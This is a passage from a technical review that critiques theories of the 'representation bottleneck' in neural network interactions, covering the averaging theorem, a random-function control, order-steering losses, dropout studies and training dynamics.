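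The U-shaped curve almost disappears for inputs the size of an image. With n = 256, F^(m) falls to 0.06 of its starting value at order 1 and 0.006 at order 2. At order 13, which is 0.05n, it is less than a ten-billionth, and it recovers only to 0.004 at the highest order. Wu and colleagues plotted the formula for different n in their study of graph networks and made the same objection. They point out that once n reaches about 100, the theorem implies that a network can learn only the very lowest orders.

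They add that networks do well at tasks such as predicting how proteins dock, which they think need higher orders. This part of their argument is weaker because nobody has measured which context orders docking needs. But the formula at the real n clearly does not match the published curves, which are high at both ends.

### Contextual variability

In 2025, Deng and colleagues restated the theorem in terms of what they call contextual variability, u(m) = C(n−2,m), the number of contexts available at order m. The formula for F^(m) is unchanged and has √u(m) in the denominator. They added a corollary that learning strength falls as contextual variability rises.

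Deng and colleagues build the intuition by extending their example of the bird's head to training. When about half the patches are visible, they argue, the contexts differ so much that the gradients for the same pair of patches point in different directions and largely cancel. They argue that when almost nothing or almost everything is visible, the contexts hardly vary and the gradients agree.

The corollary does not describe the formula quite correctly, because it ignores the order weight. With twelve variables, variability falls from 252 to 210 between orders 5 and 6, and learning strength also falls, from 0.034 to 0.031. Orders 0 and 10 both have a variability of 1, but their learning strengths differ elevenfold.

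A larger problem is that u(m) counts contexts without measuring how much they differ. The measured interactions are strong at order 0.05n, so the theory requires stable gradients there. But a 16-by-16 grid has at least 10^21 contexts at that order and roughly 10^75 at 0.5n, and averaging independent terms over either number of contexts would effectively cancel them out.

Counting the patches that differ between two contexts gives a gentler version of the idea. Two random contexts of size m differ on average in 2m[1 − m/(n−2)] patches. With n = 256, that is about 25 patches at m = 13, 47 at m = 26 and 127 at m = 127. If a pair's joint effect changes gradually as its context changes, its effects in different contexts would agree less as m approaches the middle of its range, and their average would gradually shrink. This seems a more promising explanation of a gradual slope than the theorem's,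 but it requires dropping the assumption that contexts are independent.

### A random function has the same dip

The factor 1/√C(n−2,m) comes from averaging and has little to do with gradients, since it applies to the interactions themselves as much as to their derivatives. The calculation below is not a published finding.

Suppose that every masked output v(S) is an independent random number with variance s². There is no network, no training and no relation between the score on one masked input and the score on another. Each joint effect Δv(i,j,S) adds and subtracts four of these numbers, so its variance is 4s². For a fixed pair, two different contexts never use the same masked input, so their joint effects are independent. The average over all contexts of size m therefore has a typical size of

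2s/√C(n−2,m).

This is the theorem's curve without the order weight. For twelve variables, the two curves compare as follows, with both set to 1 at order 0.

| Context order m | Number of contexts | Learning strength F^(m) | Typical size of I^(m) for a random function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.287 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.122 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.044 | 0.069 |
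| 5 | 252 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| 7 | 120 | 0.033 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.041 | 0.149 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.057 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.091 | 1 |

For the random function, the plot of interaction strength against order is a symmetric U. Measured by J^(m), which is scaled to average 1 over all orders, the strength is about 3.3 at each end and 0.2 in the middle. The usual reading of these plots would treat this as a severe representation bottleneck, even though the function is a table of random numbers.

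The calculation also applies to a trained network, for whatever part of a joint effect varies erratically from context to context. The network is not a random function, since its scores on two images that differ by one patch are usually close. Averaging over many contexts shrinks the erratic part of a joint effect but leaves the consistent part unchanged. Suppose a pair has a joint effect of 0.3 in every context, plus an erratic part with a typical size of 1. With twelve variables, its measured strength would be about 1.04 for the smallest and largest contexts and 0.31 for middle-sized ones, although the typical size of each part is the same at every context size.

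### What noise cannot explain

For images, the calculation has to allow for sampling, and the size of n matters. The 2021 paper describes splitting each image into "16 × 16 patches", which could mean a 16-by-16 grid or patches 16 pixels wide. Only the grid, which gives n = 256, makes sense for CIFAR-10, because its images are 32 pixels wide and would otherwise contain only four patches. For ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, the other reading would give a 14-by-14 grid and n = 196, the number Li and colleagues used in their measurements. The difference hardly matters here, because a pair has more than 10^16 possible contexts at 0.05n with either value of n.

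The team drew 100 contexts at each order. For a random function of 256 variables, the true I^(m) is practically zero except at the few lowest and highest orders, but the estimate is larger because an average of 100 independent effects still has a typical size one tenth that of a single effect. The estimate for a random function would therefore be the size of a single effect at the two endpoints and about a tenth of that in between. Over the 13 orders the team sampled, J^(m) would be about 4.2 at the endpoints and 0.42 everywhere else, with no difference between 0.05n and 0.5n.

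In the measured curves, by contrast, interactions are still strong well away from the endpoints, at orders where a pair has far more than 100 possible contexts, and they weaken gradually towards 0.5n. Noise cannot produce a gradual slope between 0.1n and 0.5n when every order has the same number of sampled contexts. Something about the networks, the images or the masking must make joint effects larger, or more consistent, when few or nearly all patches are visible.

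In tabular data with twelve columns, there are only 10 contexts at order 1 and 45 at order 2. Even the sampled estimate for a random function therefore falls in stages, from 1 at order 0 to about 0.32, 0.15 and 0.1 at the next three orders, and later rises in the same way. We would expect erratic effects alone to produce a smooth U on these data, so finding one adds little to the case for a bottleneck unless the measured dip is shallower or deeper than this by enough to need explaining.

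### Fitting the theorem to the curves

Deng and colleagues also tested the theorem against data. They divided F^(m) and J^(m) by their values at order 0 and plotted them together for networks trained on ImageNet. In their conference slides, they describe the two curves as "well matched".

For this comparison, they computed F^(m) using n′, the effective dimension of the network's internal representation, instead of the real n. They argue that n′ is much smaller than the number of patches because networks learn highly redundant features. They relied on this general argument and did not measure the network's dimension, so n′ could be chosen to fit the results.

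The curve depends strongly on n′. The lowest point of F^(m) is 0.031 times its value at order 0 when n′ = 12, and 0.11 times that value when n′ = 8. If n′ can be chosen freely, that choice can set the depth of the dip, so a good match in depth is weak evidence for the theory.

It is also unclear why n′ belongs in the formula. C(n−2,m) counts the sets of patches that a researcher can leave visible, and a 16-by-16 grid has 256 patches however redundant the network's features are. Redundancy could well make the gradients from different contexts similar, but then the independence assumption would be false. The effective number of independent contexts would also be smaller than C(n−2,m), but there is no particular reason for it to equal C(n′−2,m′) at a matching order m′.

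The comparison is also weak because F^(m) includes the order weight and J^(m) does not. The weight reduces the right-hand end of F^(m) to 1/(n′−1) of the height of the left. To match a measured curve whose right-hand end is half as high as its left, n′ would have to be 3, and three variables have only two context orders.

The factor w^(m) appears in F^(m) because F^(m) describes how much each order contributes to the weight update. But these contributions are summed into a single update ΔW, and every interaction responds to the whole update. To first order, I^(m)(i,j) changes by the product of its gradient with ΔW. This change has no separate factor w^(m), so a large contribution to the update does not necessarily mean a large change in the interaction. Under the theorem's assumptions, the more natural prediction for J^(m) is 1/√C(n−2,m), the curve of a random function.

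### The assumptions about the gradients

The 2021 paper checks the zero-mean assumption. The team trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet and computed ∂Δv/∂W for the weights of its first convolutional layer, using ten images, ten pairs of patches per image and 1,000 contexts. They then projected the results onto the gradients' five main directions of variation. The means were close to zero before training and after 40 epochs. For example, the mean along the first direction at 0.5n was 0.0003 after 40 epochs, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

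This supports the assumption as the paper states it, but the theorem needs a stronger assumption. The check pools all pairs and contexts, while I^(m)(i,j) averages over the contexts of one pair. If half of the pairs had a gradient of +1 in every context and the other half had −1, the pooled mean would be zero. But averaging over each pair's contexts would cancel nothing, so the gradient of I^(m) would be as large at middle orders as at the lowest and highest orders.

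So the argument depends mainly on independence between contexts. The proof asserts this independence without testing it, and the 2025 statement of the theorem does not list it as an assumption. Independence is hard to believe for images, because two random contexts that each contain half of a 16-by-16 grid share about 64 patches, and the same network processes both.

Even slight dependence between contexts greatly changes the prediction. If one pair's gradients have an average correlation of ρ between contexts, the variance of their mean over k contexts is σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/k], which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of just 0.01, averaging over 10^75 contexts would reduce the mean's typical size only to a tenth, while independence would reduce it by a factor of more than 10^37. The team could settle this with the gradients it computed, by averaging the 1,000 contexts for each pair separately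 and measuring how much the result shrinks.

Wu and colleagues questioned a different assumption, the 2021 theorem's description of the gradients as normally distributed. They ran a standard normality test on two graph networks that predict the energy of a system of particles. The test rejected normality for both, trained and untrained, with p-values below one in a million. This matters less than they suggest, because the proof uses only the gradients' mean, variance and independence. The formula would still hold if the gradients had a different distribution.

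Their objection that the gradients depend on the size of the context is better supported, including by Deng and colleagues' own check. Along the first direction, at context sizes of 0.05n, 0.5n and 0.95n, the standard deviation was 0.10, 0.17 and 0.23 before training and 0.40, 0.87 and 1.55 after 40 epochs. Deng and colleagues reply that these differences are negligible compared with the differences in √C(n−2,m). That is correct if the contexts are independent, but if they are not, the nearly fourfold change in standard deviation after training could matter a great deal.

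Without averaging over contexts, the gradients of the joint effects grow steadily with context size along all five directions, both before and after training. In this network, at least, the bottleneck therefore can't be explained by a weak training signal to individual joint effects at middle orders. Any weakness in the signal could only come from cancellation when the effects are averaged.

### Networks before training

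If the dip comes from the way networks learn, it should be absent before training. To test this, Wu and colleagues used code that Deng and colleagues had released to measure J^(m) for a ResNet-50 and a small MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, first with random weights and then at intervals over 200 epochs of training. MLP-Mixer is an image classifier that uses fully connected layers, instead of sliding local filters, to combine patches from anywhere in the picture.

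Before training, interactions were already much stronger at orders below 0.2n and above 0.8n than in between, and the curves changed only slightly during training. The 2025 curves show this U shape from epoch 10 onwards, but not whether it existed before training. This result is the strongest evidence against the gradient explanation, because the theorem describes how weight updates favour some orders over others, and no updates have happened at epoch 0.

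Wu and colleagues call the untrained network's curve the "data distribution" of interactions, which is misleading because the curve also depends on the architecture, the random weights, the masking and the measure. They attribute its shape to the locality of convolutional filters, but locality cannot fully explain it, since MLP-Mixer has no such filters and started with a similar curve. Their description of MLP-Mixer is also unclear, because they write both that its learned curve is much smoother than the ResNet's and that neither network's curve changed much from its starting point.

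The control shows that a U-shaped spectrum in a trained image network is no evidence that training produced it. It does not show that the U is only noise. With 100 sampled contexts, a random function would be flat at 0.1n and 0.2n, but these untrained networks still had raised interactions there. An untrained network is a structured function whose score changes in a fairly orderly way as patches appear. Baseline values and the scale of the score may also affect its response to masked images.

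Wu and colleagues' graph networks create the opposite difficulty for the theorem, because training moved interactions toward middle orders. They studied EGNN, which they set up to link each atom to its eight nearest neighbours, and Molformer, a transformer that links every pair of atoms. On QM8, a dataset of small molecules, untrained networks had their strongest interactions at orders up to 0.3n. After training, EGNN's interactions were strongest between 0.5n and 0.8n, and Molformer's had grown most between 0.4n and 0.6n. On QM7, a smaller dataset of the same kind, EGNN's spectrum had a spike at m = 9 after training.

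The theorem isn't limited to images, so it should also apply to molecules. The molecules had between 10 and 18 atoms. With 18 atoms, each pair has 12,870 contexts of eight other atoms. If the gradients from these contexts were independent, their average would be more than 100 times smaller than a typical single gradient. The networks still learned strong middle-order interactions, which suggests that atoms' joint effects are consistent across contexts of that size. This is chemically plausible, since groups of a few atoms often determine how a molecule behaves. EGNN's spike is also close to the number of neighbours the researchers chose, which suggests that the way they constructed the graph is one cause.

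The measurements differ from those on images in ways that could affect the comparison. Wu and colleagues deleted the masked atoms instead of replacing them with baseline values, and rebuilt the links between the remaining atoms. They counted the pair itself in m, so their m = 9 is context order 7, and they left out the empty context, where the theorem predicts the greatest strength. Even so, the theorem predicts that strength falls from order 1 to the middle orders, but in the trained networks it rises.

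### Shuffled labels and absolute effects

Two further controls would help separate the effects of learning from those of measurement. One is to train an image network on shuffled labels, which large networks can memorize even though the labels are unrelated to what the pictures show. If the spectrum had the same U shape as with correct labels, the shape could not reflect which visual concepts are useful or easy to learn. A markedly different spectrum would show that training on real categories contributes to the shape. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the two bottleneck papers report this test for context order.

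J^(m) takes the absolute value after averaging over contexts, so positive and negative effects can cancel. The more informative control takes the absolute value of each Δv(i,j,S) before averaging, which prevents this. For a random function, the control is flat across orders because every joint effect has the same typical size. If networks make little use of pairs in half-visible images, the dip should remain.

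Wu and colleagues come close to this in tasks where a network predicts something for each node, such as the force on an atom. They measured how much the output for node i changed when they removed node j, and took the size of that change before averaging over contexts. Training shifted the strength to orders below 0.3n for atoms in moving molecules and above 0.7n for particles joined by springs. They describe both as shifts towards one end, not as a U. However, they measured the effect of one node on another, which is a single difference between two outputs, whereas a joint effect is a difference between two such differences. These are also graph networks, whose other spectra have no U shape either.

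On images, the test would need no new masked inputs, because every estimate of J^(m) already computes the individual joint effects. The researcher would only have to take their absolute values one step earlier.

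## Training networks to favour low, middle or high orders

Most of the spectra so far come from networks trained in the ordinary way, so they cannot show how strengthening or weakening an order would affect accuracy or overfitting. In 2021, Deng and colleagues tested this by adding loss terms that strengthen or weaken chosen context orders, then comparing the resulting networks. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is another intervention, and two research groups have argued that it suppresses interactions.

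### Isolating a range of context orders

The method compares a network's scores on two masked versions of an image. S1 is a random set containing a fraction r1 of the patches, and S2 is a larger set that includes all of S1 and contains a fraction r2. Deng and colleagues define

Δu(r1,r2) = the mean of v(S2) − (r2/r1)·v(S1) over random choices of S1 and S2.

The factor r2/r1 removes any part of the score that grows in proportion to the number of visible patches. Suppose r1 = 0.3, r2 = 0.7, and the score for the correct category is 0 when all patches are masked. If each patch contributes separately, the score might be 3 with 30% of the patches visible and 7 with 70%, so Δu = 7 − (7/3) × 3 = 0. If the two scores are 1 and 9, Δu is about 6.7, because the patches add more together than separately. If they are 6 and 9, Δu is −5, because the later patches add less than the earlier ones.

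Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper breaks this difference down by context order. It applies the decomposition of v(N) to a random set of k patches, whose average score is

v(∅) + k·μ̄ + Σ_m (k−1−m)·Ī^(m), for m from 0 to k−2.

Here μ̄ is the average effect of a single patch and Ī^(m) is the average of I^(m)(i,j) over all pairs. Let k1 = r1·n and k2 = r2·n. Subtracting k2/k1 times the expression for k1 patches from the expression for k2 patches cancels the single-patch effects. Apart from a multiple of v(∅), this leaves each Ī^(m) with the weight

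- (k2/k1 − 1)(m+1) for m ≤ k1−2,
- k2−1−m for k1−2 < m ≤ k2−2,
- 0 for larger m.

The weights form a triangle when plotted against m, peaking at k1−1 and reaching zero at k2−1. The difference therefore excludes orders above r2·n but includes every order below r1·n. About r1/r2 of the total weight lies below the peak, which is 43% for the pair (0.3, 0.7) and 67% for (0.6, 0.9). Deng and colleagues' theorem shows that the subtraction cancels only the single-patch effects, although they wrote in 2025 that it cancels all interactions shared by the two sets.

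When r1 = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so they use the average of v(S2) minus v(∅) instead. The single-patch effects then remain, and the weight is highest at order 0.

### The encouraging and penalizing losses

The network has a score for each category, so Δu also has a value for each category. A softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities, converts these values into a prediction. The encouraging loss L+(r1,r2) is the usual classification loss applied to this prediction, so minimizing it trains the network to identify the category from Δu alone. The penalizing loss L−(r1,r2) is the negative entropy of the same prediction. Minimizing it makes the probabilities as equal as possible, so that Δu gives no information about the category. The full training loss is

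Loss = classification loss + λ1·L+ + λ2·L−,

where λ1 and λ2 set the strength of each term.

Deng and colleagues first tested the losses by training AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet. L+ with (r1, r2) set to (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.9) raised the normalized strength J^(m) for orders between r1·n and r2·n. L− with (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.5) lowered J^(m) between the corresponding bounds. Theorem 2 does not explain why L+ had its main effect between r1·n and r2·n rather than over the whole range from 0 to r2·n. Larger values of λ produced larger changes. On CIFAR-10, combining L+(0.2, 0.4) with L+(0.6, 0.8) gave a spectrum with two peaks.

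These results show that networks can learn strong middle-order interactions when trained with a loss that encourages them. The usual dip at middle orders is therefore not caused by a limit on what these architectures can represent.

### Four kinds of network and their accuracy

For the main comparison, Deng and colleagues trained four versions of each network. The normal version had no extra loss. The low-order version used L−(0.7, 1) to penalize high orders, the middle-order version used L+(0.3, 0.7), and the high-order version used L−(0, 0.5) to penalize low orders. The measured spectra shifted as intended. Test accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

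| Data and network | Normal | Low-order | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 88.52 | 86.97 | 86.65 | 88.68 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 90.50 | 89.99 | 90.29 | 90.84 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 90.61 | 89.74 | 90.03 | 90.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.00 | 58.68 | 53.88 | 56.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 56.16 | 55.60 | 55.84 | 55.36 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-19 | 52.56 | 55.04 | 53.36 | 53.28 |

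The high-order version is the most accurate for all three architectures on CIFAR-10, but it beats the normal one by at most 0.34 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the low-order version is best for AlexNet and VGG-19, and the normal one for VGG-16. Deng and colleagues describe the differences as within one percentage point, but several in the table are larger, up to 4.80 points between the low-order and middle-order versions of AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet.

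It is hard to tell which of these differences are real. The 50 Tiny-ImageNet categories have 2,500 validation images in total, so the standard error of each accuracy is about one percentage point. The paper also reports only one accuracy for each network, without showing how much it varies between training runs. No order has a consistent advantage across the two datasets. Deng and colleagues conclude that networks do not need low-order or high-order interactions to classify well, and that middle-order interactions can also be informative.

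### Loss gaps and overconfidence

Deng and colleagues also compared losses in the 2025 paper, and the order has a much clearer effect on these. The loss gap is test loss minus training loss, so the test loss in the last column is the training loss plus the gap. Each cell gives the values for the low-order, normal and high-order networks in turn.

| Data and network | Training loss | Loss gap | Test loss |
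|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.093, 0.004, 0.004 | 0.384, 0.580, 0.761 | 0.477, 0.584, 0.765 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.059, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.396, 0.507, 0.614 | 0.455, 0.509, 0.616 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.188, 0.016, 0.027 | 1.66, 2.76, 2.88 | 1.85, 2.78, 2.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.226, 0.006, 0.011 | 1.75, 2.98, 3.35 | 1.98, 2.99, 3.36 |

In all four rows, the gap is smallest for low-order networks, larger for normal networks and largest for high-order networks. Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order networks fit the training data less closely but generalize better, and that high-order networks overfit. They rank middle-order networks in between, but report no losses for them on images.

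The low-order networks also have lower loss on test images, so the smaller gap is not just a result of higher training loss. But on CIFAR-10, the low-order AlexNet is less accurate than the normal one. A network can have both lower loss and lower accuracy because loss depends on confidence, while accuracy depends only on whether the top category is correct. The loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct category, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

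For example, suppose two networks each classify 88 of 100 test images correctly. The first assigns the correct category a probability of 95% when it is right and 2% when it is wrong, which gives an average test loss of 0.51. The second assigns 99.9% and 0.1%, which gives 0.83. If both classify every training image correctly, again with probabilities of 95% and 99.9%, their training losses are 0.05 and 0.001. The gap between test and training loss is then 0.46 for the first network and 0.83 for the second, although both make the same number of mistakes.

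The measured losses on CIFAR-10 look much like this. The low-order penalty might also reduce confidence directly. It makes the prediction from v(N) − 1.43·v(S1) as even as possible, and the network can shrink any mismatch between the two terms by making all its scores smaller. This would make it less confident on intact images, which would raise the training loss but reduce the loss on images it misclassifies. The high-order penalty has no such direct effect because it does not use the score on the intact image.

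Deng and colleagues could check this by dividing all of each network's scores by a single constant, chosen on separate data to minimize the loss. This changes confidence without changing which category scores highest. If the test losses then became nearly equal, overconfidence would explain most of the difference. They do not report such a test.

On tabular data, overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks also differ in training accuracy. For MLP-8 on the television commercials, the high-order version reached nearly 100% training accuracy while its validation loss climbed steeply. The low-order version had much lower training accuracy, and its accuracy on new rows was almost the same as on training rows. This suggests that the high-order version memorized more rows. But the two versions had similar final test accuracies, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the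 high-order version's better fit offsetting its worse generalization. The low-order version's small gap between training and test accuracy therefore comes mainly from its lower training accuracy.

### The test of global structure

Deng and colleagues also asked whether high-order networks rely more on the overall arrangement of an image. They masked the same number of patches either at random or around the edges, which left the centre whole. They plotted accuracy against the share of patches left visible for each method, and used the area between the two curves to measure how much a network relies on that arrangement.

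For AlexNet and VGG-16 on both datasets, the high-order versions had the largest area, with much higher accuracy when the centre was intact. The low-order versions showed little difference on CIFAR-10 and did better with scattered patches on Tiny-ImageNet. Deng and colleagues suggest that neighbouring patches contain much of the same information, so scattered patches give these networks more information to use. Normal and middle-order networks fell in between. Because photographs usually have their subject in the middle, the team also tested keeping a block at a random position. The high-order networks still had a larger area than the normal ones.

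The main problem is that the training losses use the same random masking as one of the two curves. L−(0, 0.5) uses images with a random half of the patches masked, and trains the network to give no more information about the category than it would on a fully masked image. It therefore trains the network to be inaccurate on randomly masked images. The loss does not train on images with an intact central block, so the network can remain accurate on those. The low-order loss has the opposite effect, since it trains the network to give an image with 70% of its patches visible about 70% of the score it gives the full image. The differences in area would probably appear even if none of the networks had learned anything new about the structure of objects.

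A fairer test would avoid masks, for instance by shuffling the patches of a complete image, which changes their arrangement but keeps every patch. A network that relies on global structure should then lose more accuracy than one that relies on individual patches.

### Training on masked images

The same difficulty affects the whole experiment, because both losses require the network to process masked images during training. The losses therefore act as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They also require more computation. On CIFAR-10, training AlexNet took 0.46 hours normally, 1.36 hours with L+ and 1.27 hours with L−.

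Data augmentation can change what a network learns even when it isn't meant to change the network's interactions. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that it alters the relative importance of features and can make a network more likely to learn informative features that are otherwise hard to learn. They supported this with a mathematical analysis of a two-layer convolutional network and with experiments. A network trained to favour certain orders could therefore differ from a normally trained one because of the altered images rather than because of the orders it favours.

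As with pretraining on masked images, exposure to masks could change the spectrum without changing how the network handles intact images. For example, a normal network could have an added rule that gives every category the same probability whenever at least half the patches have the baseline colour. This network would satisfy L−(0, 0.5) perfectly and have no interactions at orders well below 0.5n. On intact photographs, it would behave identically to the normal network, with the same accuracy, loss and score v(N), but the decomposition would attribute that score to different orders.

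Real steered networks may not contain such a rule, and their different test losses show that they treat intact images somewhat differently. But the example gives a simple reason why accuracy might barely change when the spectrum changes greatly. It also means that the shift in J^(m) shows only that the training losses changed the network's scores on masked images, which they train directly.

This objection applies only partly to accuracy, training loss, the loss gap and the later attacks on steered networks, because the researchers measured these on unmasked inputs. The networks do differ on these measures, but augmentation could still be the cause. The objection applies fully to the structure test, which measures accuracy on masked images.

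A useful control would be to train a network on the same masked images with the ordinary classification loss. If its loss gap resembled that of a steered network, the choice of orders would matter little. The researchers could also measure the spectrum with different replacements for masked patches, such as blurred or random ones, to check whether the network had learned to respond to one particular kind of mask.

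### Dropout and the strength of interactions

Dropout sets a random share of a network's inputs or internal activations to zero at each training step, and is normally switched off after training. Zhang and colleagues argue in their dropout paper that the method reduces overfitting by weakening interactions.

The proof considers a pair of activations and a context of s other activations, of which r survive dropout. The Harsanyi dividend of the pair plus q members of the context disappears if dropout removes any of those q, so the share of such sets that survives is C(r,q)/C(s,q). With s = 10 and r = 5, this share is 50% for q = 1, 22% for q = 2, 8% for q = 3 and 0.4% for q = 5. Dropout therefore removes large combinations much more often than small ones.

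Zhang and colleagues conclude that dropout weakens the total interaction by assuming that effects of different sizes mostly have the same sign. Without this assumption, dropout can strengthen an interaction. In the earlier OR of four inputs, a pair has no joint effect when both other inputs are present. If each of the other two drops out with probability 0.5, both are missing a quarter of the time, and the joint effect is then −1. Dropout therefore changes the average interaction from 0 to −0.25.

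The proof also covers only the effect of dropout on the interactions of a fixed network function, so it does not establish that a network trained with dropout will have weaker interactions once dropout is off. That part of the claim depends on experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-11 on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with different drop rates. Interaction strength below is the average absolute value of the pairwise index over activations, in units of 10⁻⁷.

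| Drop rate | AlexNet accuracy (%) | AlexNet interaction strength | VGG-11 accuracy (%) | VGG-11 interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2 | 21.73 | 61.9 | 9.26 |
| 0.1 | 67.1 | 15.90 | 61.7 | 9.21 |
| 0.3 | 66.6 | 8.77 | 61.5 | 9.15 |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 8.39 | 60.9 | 8.01 |
| 0.7 | 66.1 | 5.24 | 58.1 | 6.17 |
| 0.9 | 57.0 | 3.93 | 28.5 | 2.69 |

In both networks, interactions weaken with each increase in the dropout rate, as the argument predicts, but accuracy does not track interaction strength. AlexNet's accuracy peaks at a dropout rate of 0.5, while any amount of dropout reduces VGG-11's accuracy.

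The team then penalized interactions directly. Their interaction loss takes two random groups of activations, each 5% of the total, and penalizes the square of the groups' joint effect in a random context. The loss squares each effect before averaging over contexts, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. At the best setting, accuracy rose to 70.0% for AlexNet and 66.3% for VGG-11, well above the best result with dropout. When the penalty was too strong, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 64.3%.

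This is good evidence that the interaction loss helps when training data are scarce, but not that interaction strength determines accuracy. For BERT on a sentiment task, the network with dropout and the one with the weakest interaction penalty both reached 77.1%, although interactions were about 140 times stronger in the network with dropout. Computing the penalty also requires running the network on partly zeroed activations, so the penalty has some of the same augmentation effect as L+ and L−. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that interprets dropout as data augmentation.

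Their evidence linking interactions to overfitting comes from a test in which 5% of the training images had random incorrect labels. They trained the network until the training loss was almost zero, so it must have memorized the mislabelled images. Average interaction strength on these images was 1.7 times as high as on ordinary ones for MNIST (handwritten digits), 1.1 times for Tiny-ImageNet and 1.8 times for CelebA (faces). This supports a connection between interactions and memorization, but the measure averages over all context orders, so the result does not show that high orders are responsible.

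According to *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), if dropout removes a fraction α of the n inputs, no pair can have more than (1−α)n − 2 others as context, so the higher orders disappear, while low orders change only slightly. But the effect on low orders depends on the drop rate. By the formula for the average score of k patches, dropping half of 256 inputs leaves 50% of the contribution from order 0, 33% from order 64 and 5% from order 120.

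### Dropout and the size of interactions

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, give a simpler account based on set order. An effect that needs k variables survives only if dropout keeps all k, which happens with probability (1−p)^k if each variable is dropped with probability p. They prove that dropout on the inputs shrinks the average of a k-variable effect by this factor, and that the factor is exact for products that become zero when any one variable is zero. The gradients for the effect shrink in the same way, so Lengerich et al. call (1−p)^k an effective learning rate.

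At p = 0.5, the rate is 50% for single variables, 25% for pairs, 12.5% for triples and 6.25% for sets of four. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for sets of four, but its formula gives that value for triples.) For a set of ten, the rate is about 0.1%.

Standard software usually also divides the surviving values by 1−p, a step the theorem does not include. For a product of inputs, this rescaling restores the average exactly. At p = 0.5, a product of four inputs is kept one time in sixteen, and is then sixteen times its original value. Dropout would still make such a product harder to learn, because it adds noise.

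Lengerich and colleagues argue that the falling rate roughly cancels the growing number of possible interactions, but the cancellation is far from complete at ordinary drop rates. With 25 inputs there are 300 pairs and 12,650 sets of four, and multiplying these by their rates at p = 0.5 gives 75 and 791. The product keeps rising until k = 8. It would fall from single variables to pairs only if the drop rate exceeded 92%. Dropout at p = 0.5 still reduces the total over all sizes from about 33.5 million to about 25,000.

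Their experiments avoid the main weakness of the steering studies, which is measuring interactions by masking. They fit shallow decision trees to the trained network's outputs, then fit deeper trees to what the shallow trees could not explain. A tree of depth k can combine at most k variables, so each stage estimates the effects of a single order. An effect counts as a k-variable interaction only if no smaller group of variables explains it. In tests on networks trained to reproduce known functions, the method overestimated high-order effects with 100 samples but became more accurate with 1,000 and 10,000.

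In the clearest experiment, Lengerich and colleagues generated 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and a target unrelated to any of them, so every effect the network learned was spurious. In networks with 32 units per hidden layer, dropout on either the inputs or the activations reduced the learned effects, especially those of larger sets of inputs. With 128 units per layer, dropout on activations made little difference, while dropout on inputs remained effective. This fits their theory that the effect of activation dropout depends on how many hidden units interact, not how many inputs.

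Other common ways of limiting overfitting did not have the same selective effect. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced high-order interactions only modestly, and when it was very strong, the networks learned to give the same output for every input. Early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data fully, did not target interactions by itself. It worked better with dropout, because dropout delayed the learning of larger interactions.

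If this account is right, dropout should hurt performance when a task depends on real interactions. To test this, Lengerich and colleagues added k random features and a new category to a dataset of newsgroup posts. The new category was correct only when all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best drop rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. The evidence for this trend is weak, since for k = 3 the rates 0.125 and 0.25 both gave 41% accuracy, and no dropout gave 39%.

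Data on bicycle hire in New York provide a more natural test, because demand depends on combinations of variables, such as the hour and the day of the week. The best dropout rate was zero. Networks with high rates made larger errors on new data because dropout suppressed useful interactions among two or three variables.

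## How interactions change during training and carry over to test data

Other experiments record which interactions a network has at each stage of training, without intervening as dropout and the order losses do. They classify interactions by set order, the number of variables in an AND or OR interaction. Their spectra look like the opposite of the U-shaped curve. Untrained networks have their strongest interactions at middle set orders. Training first weakens all but the smallest interactions, then adds progressively larger ones at about the time overfitting begins.

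*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* reported this pattern in May 2024. Later that year, Ren, Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements and added a theory in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*.

### The two phases

To keep the number of masked inputs manageable, the researchers chose ten variables from each input. For most images, they divided an early layer's feature map into an 8-by-8 grid and drew ten patches at random from the central 6-by-6 region. They masked a patch by setting its features to zero. For sentences, they chose ten words, leaving out punctuation and very common words, and masked a word by replacing it with BERT's mask token. For point clouds, they grouped the points into 30 clusters, chose ten, and masked a cluster by moving its points to its centre.

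Ren and colleagues then extracted AND and OR interactions from the 1,024 masked versions of each input. They counted an interaction as salient if its absolute value was at least 3% of the average change in score from masking all ten variables. For each order, they summed the absolute values of the salient interactions, averaged over 50 test inputs, and divided by the mean over all orders. They tested AlexNet and VGG networks on four image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs), two small BERT models on movie-review sentences, and DGCNN on point clouds.

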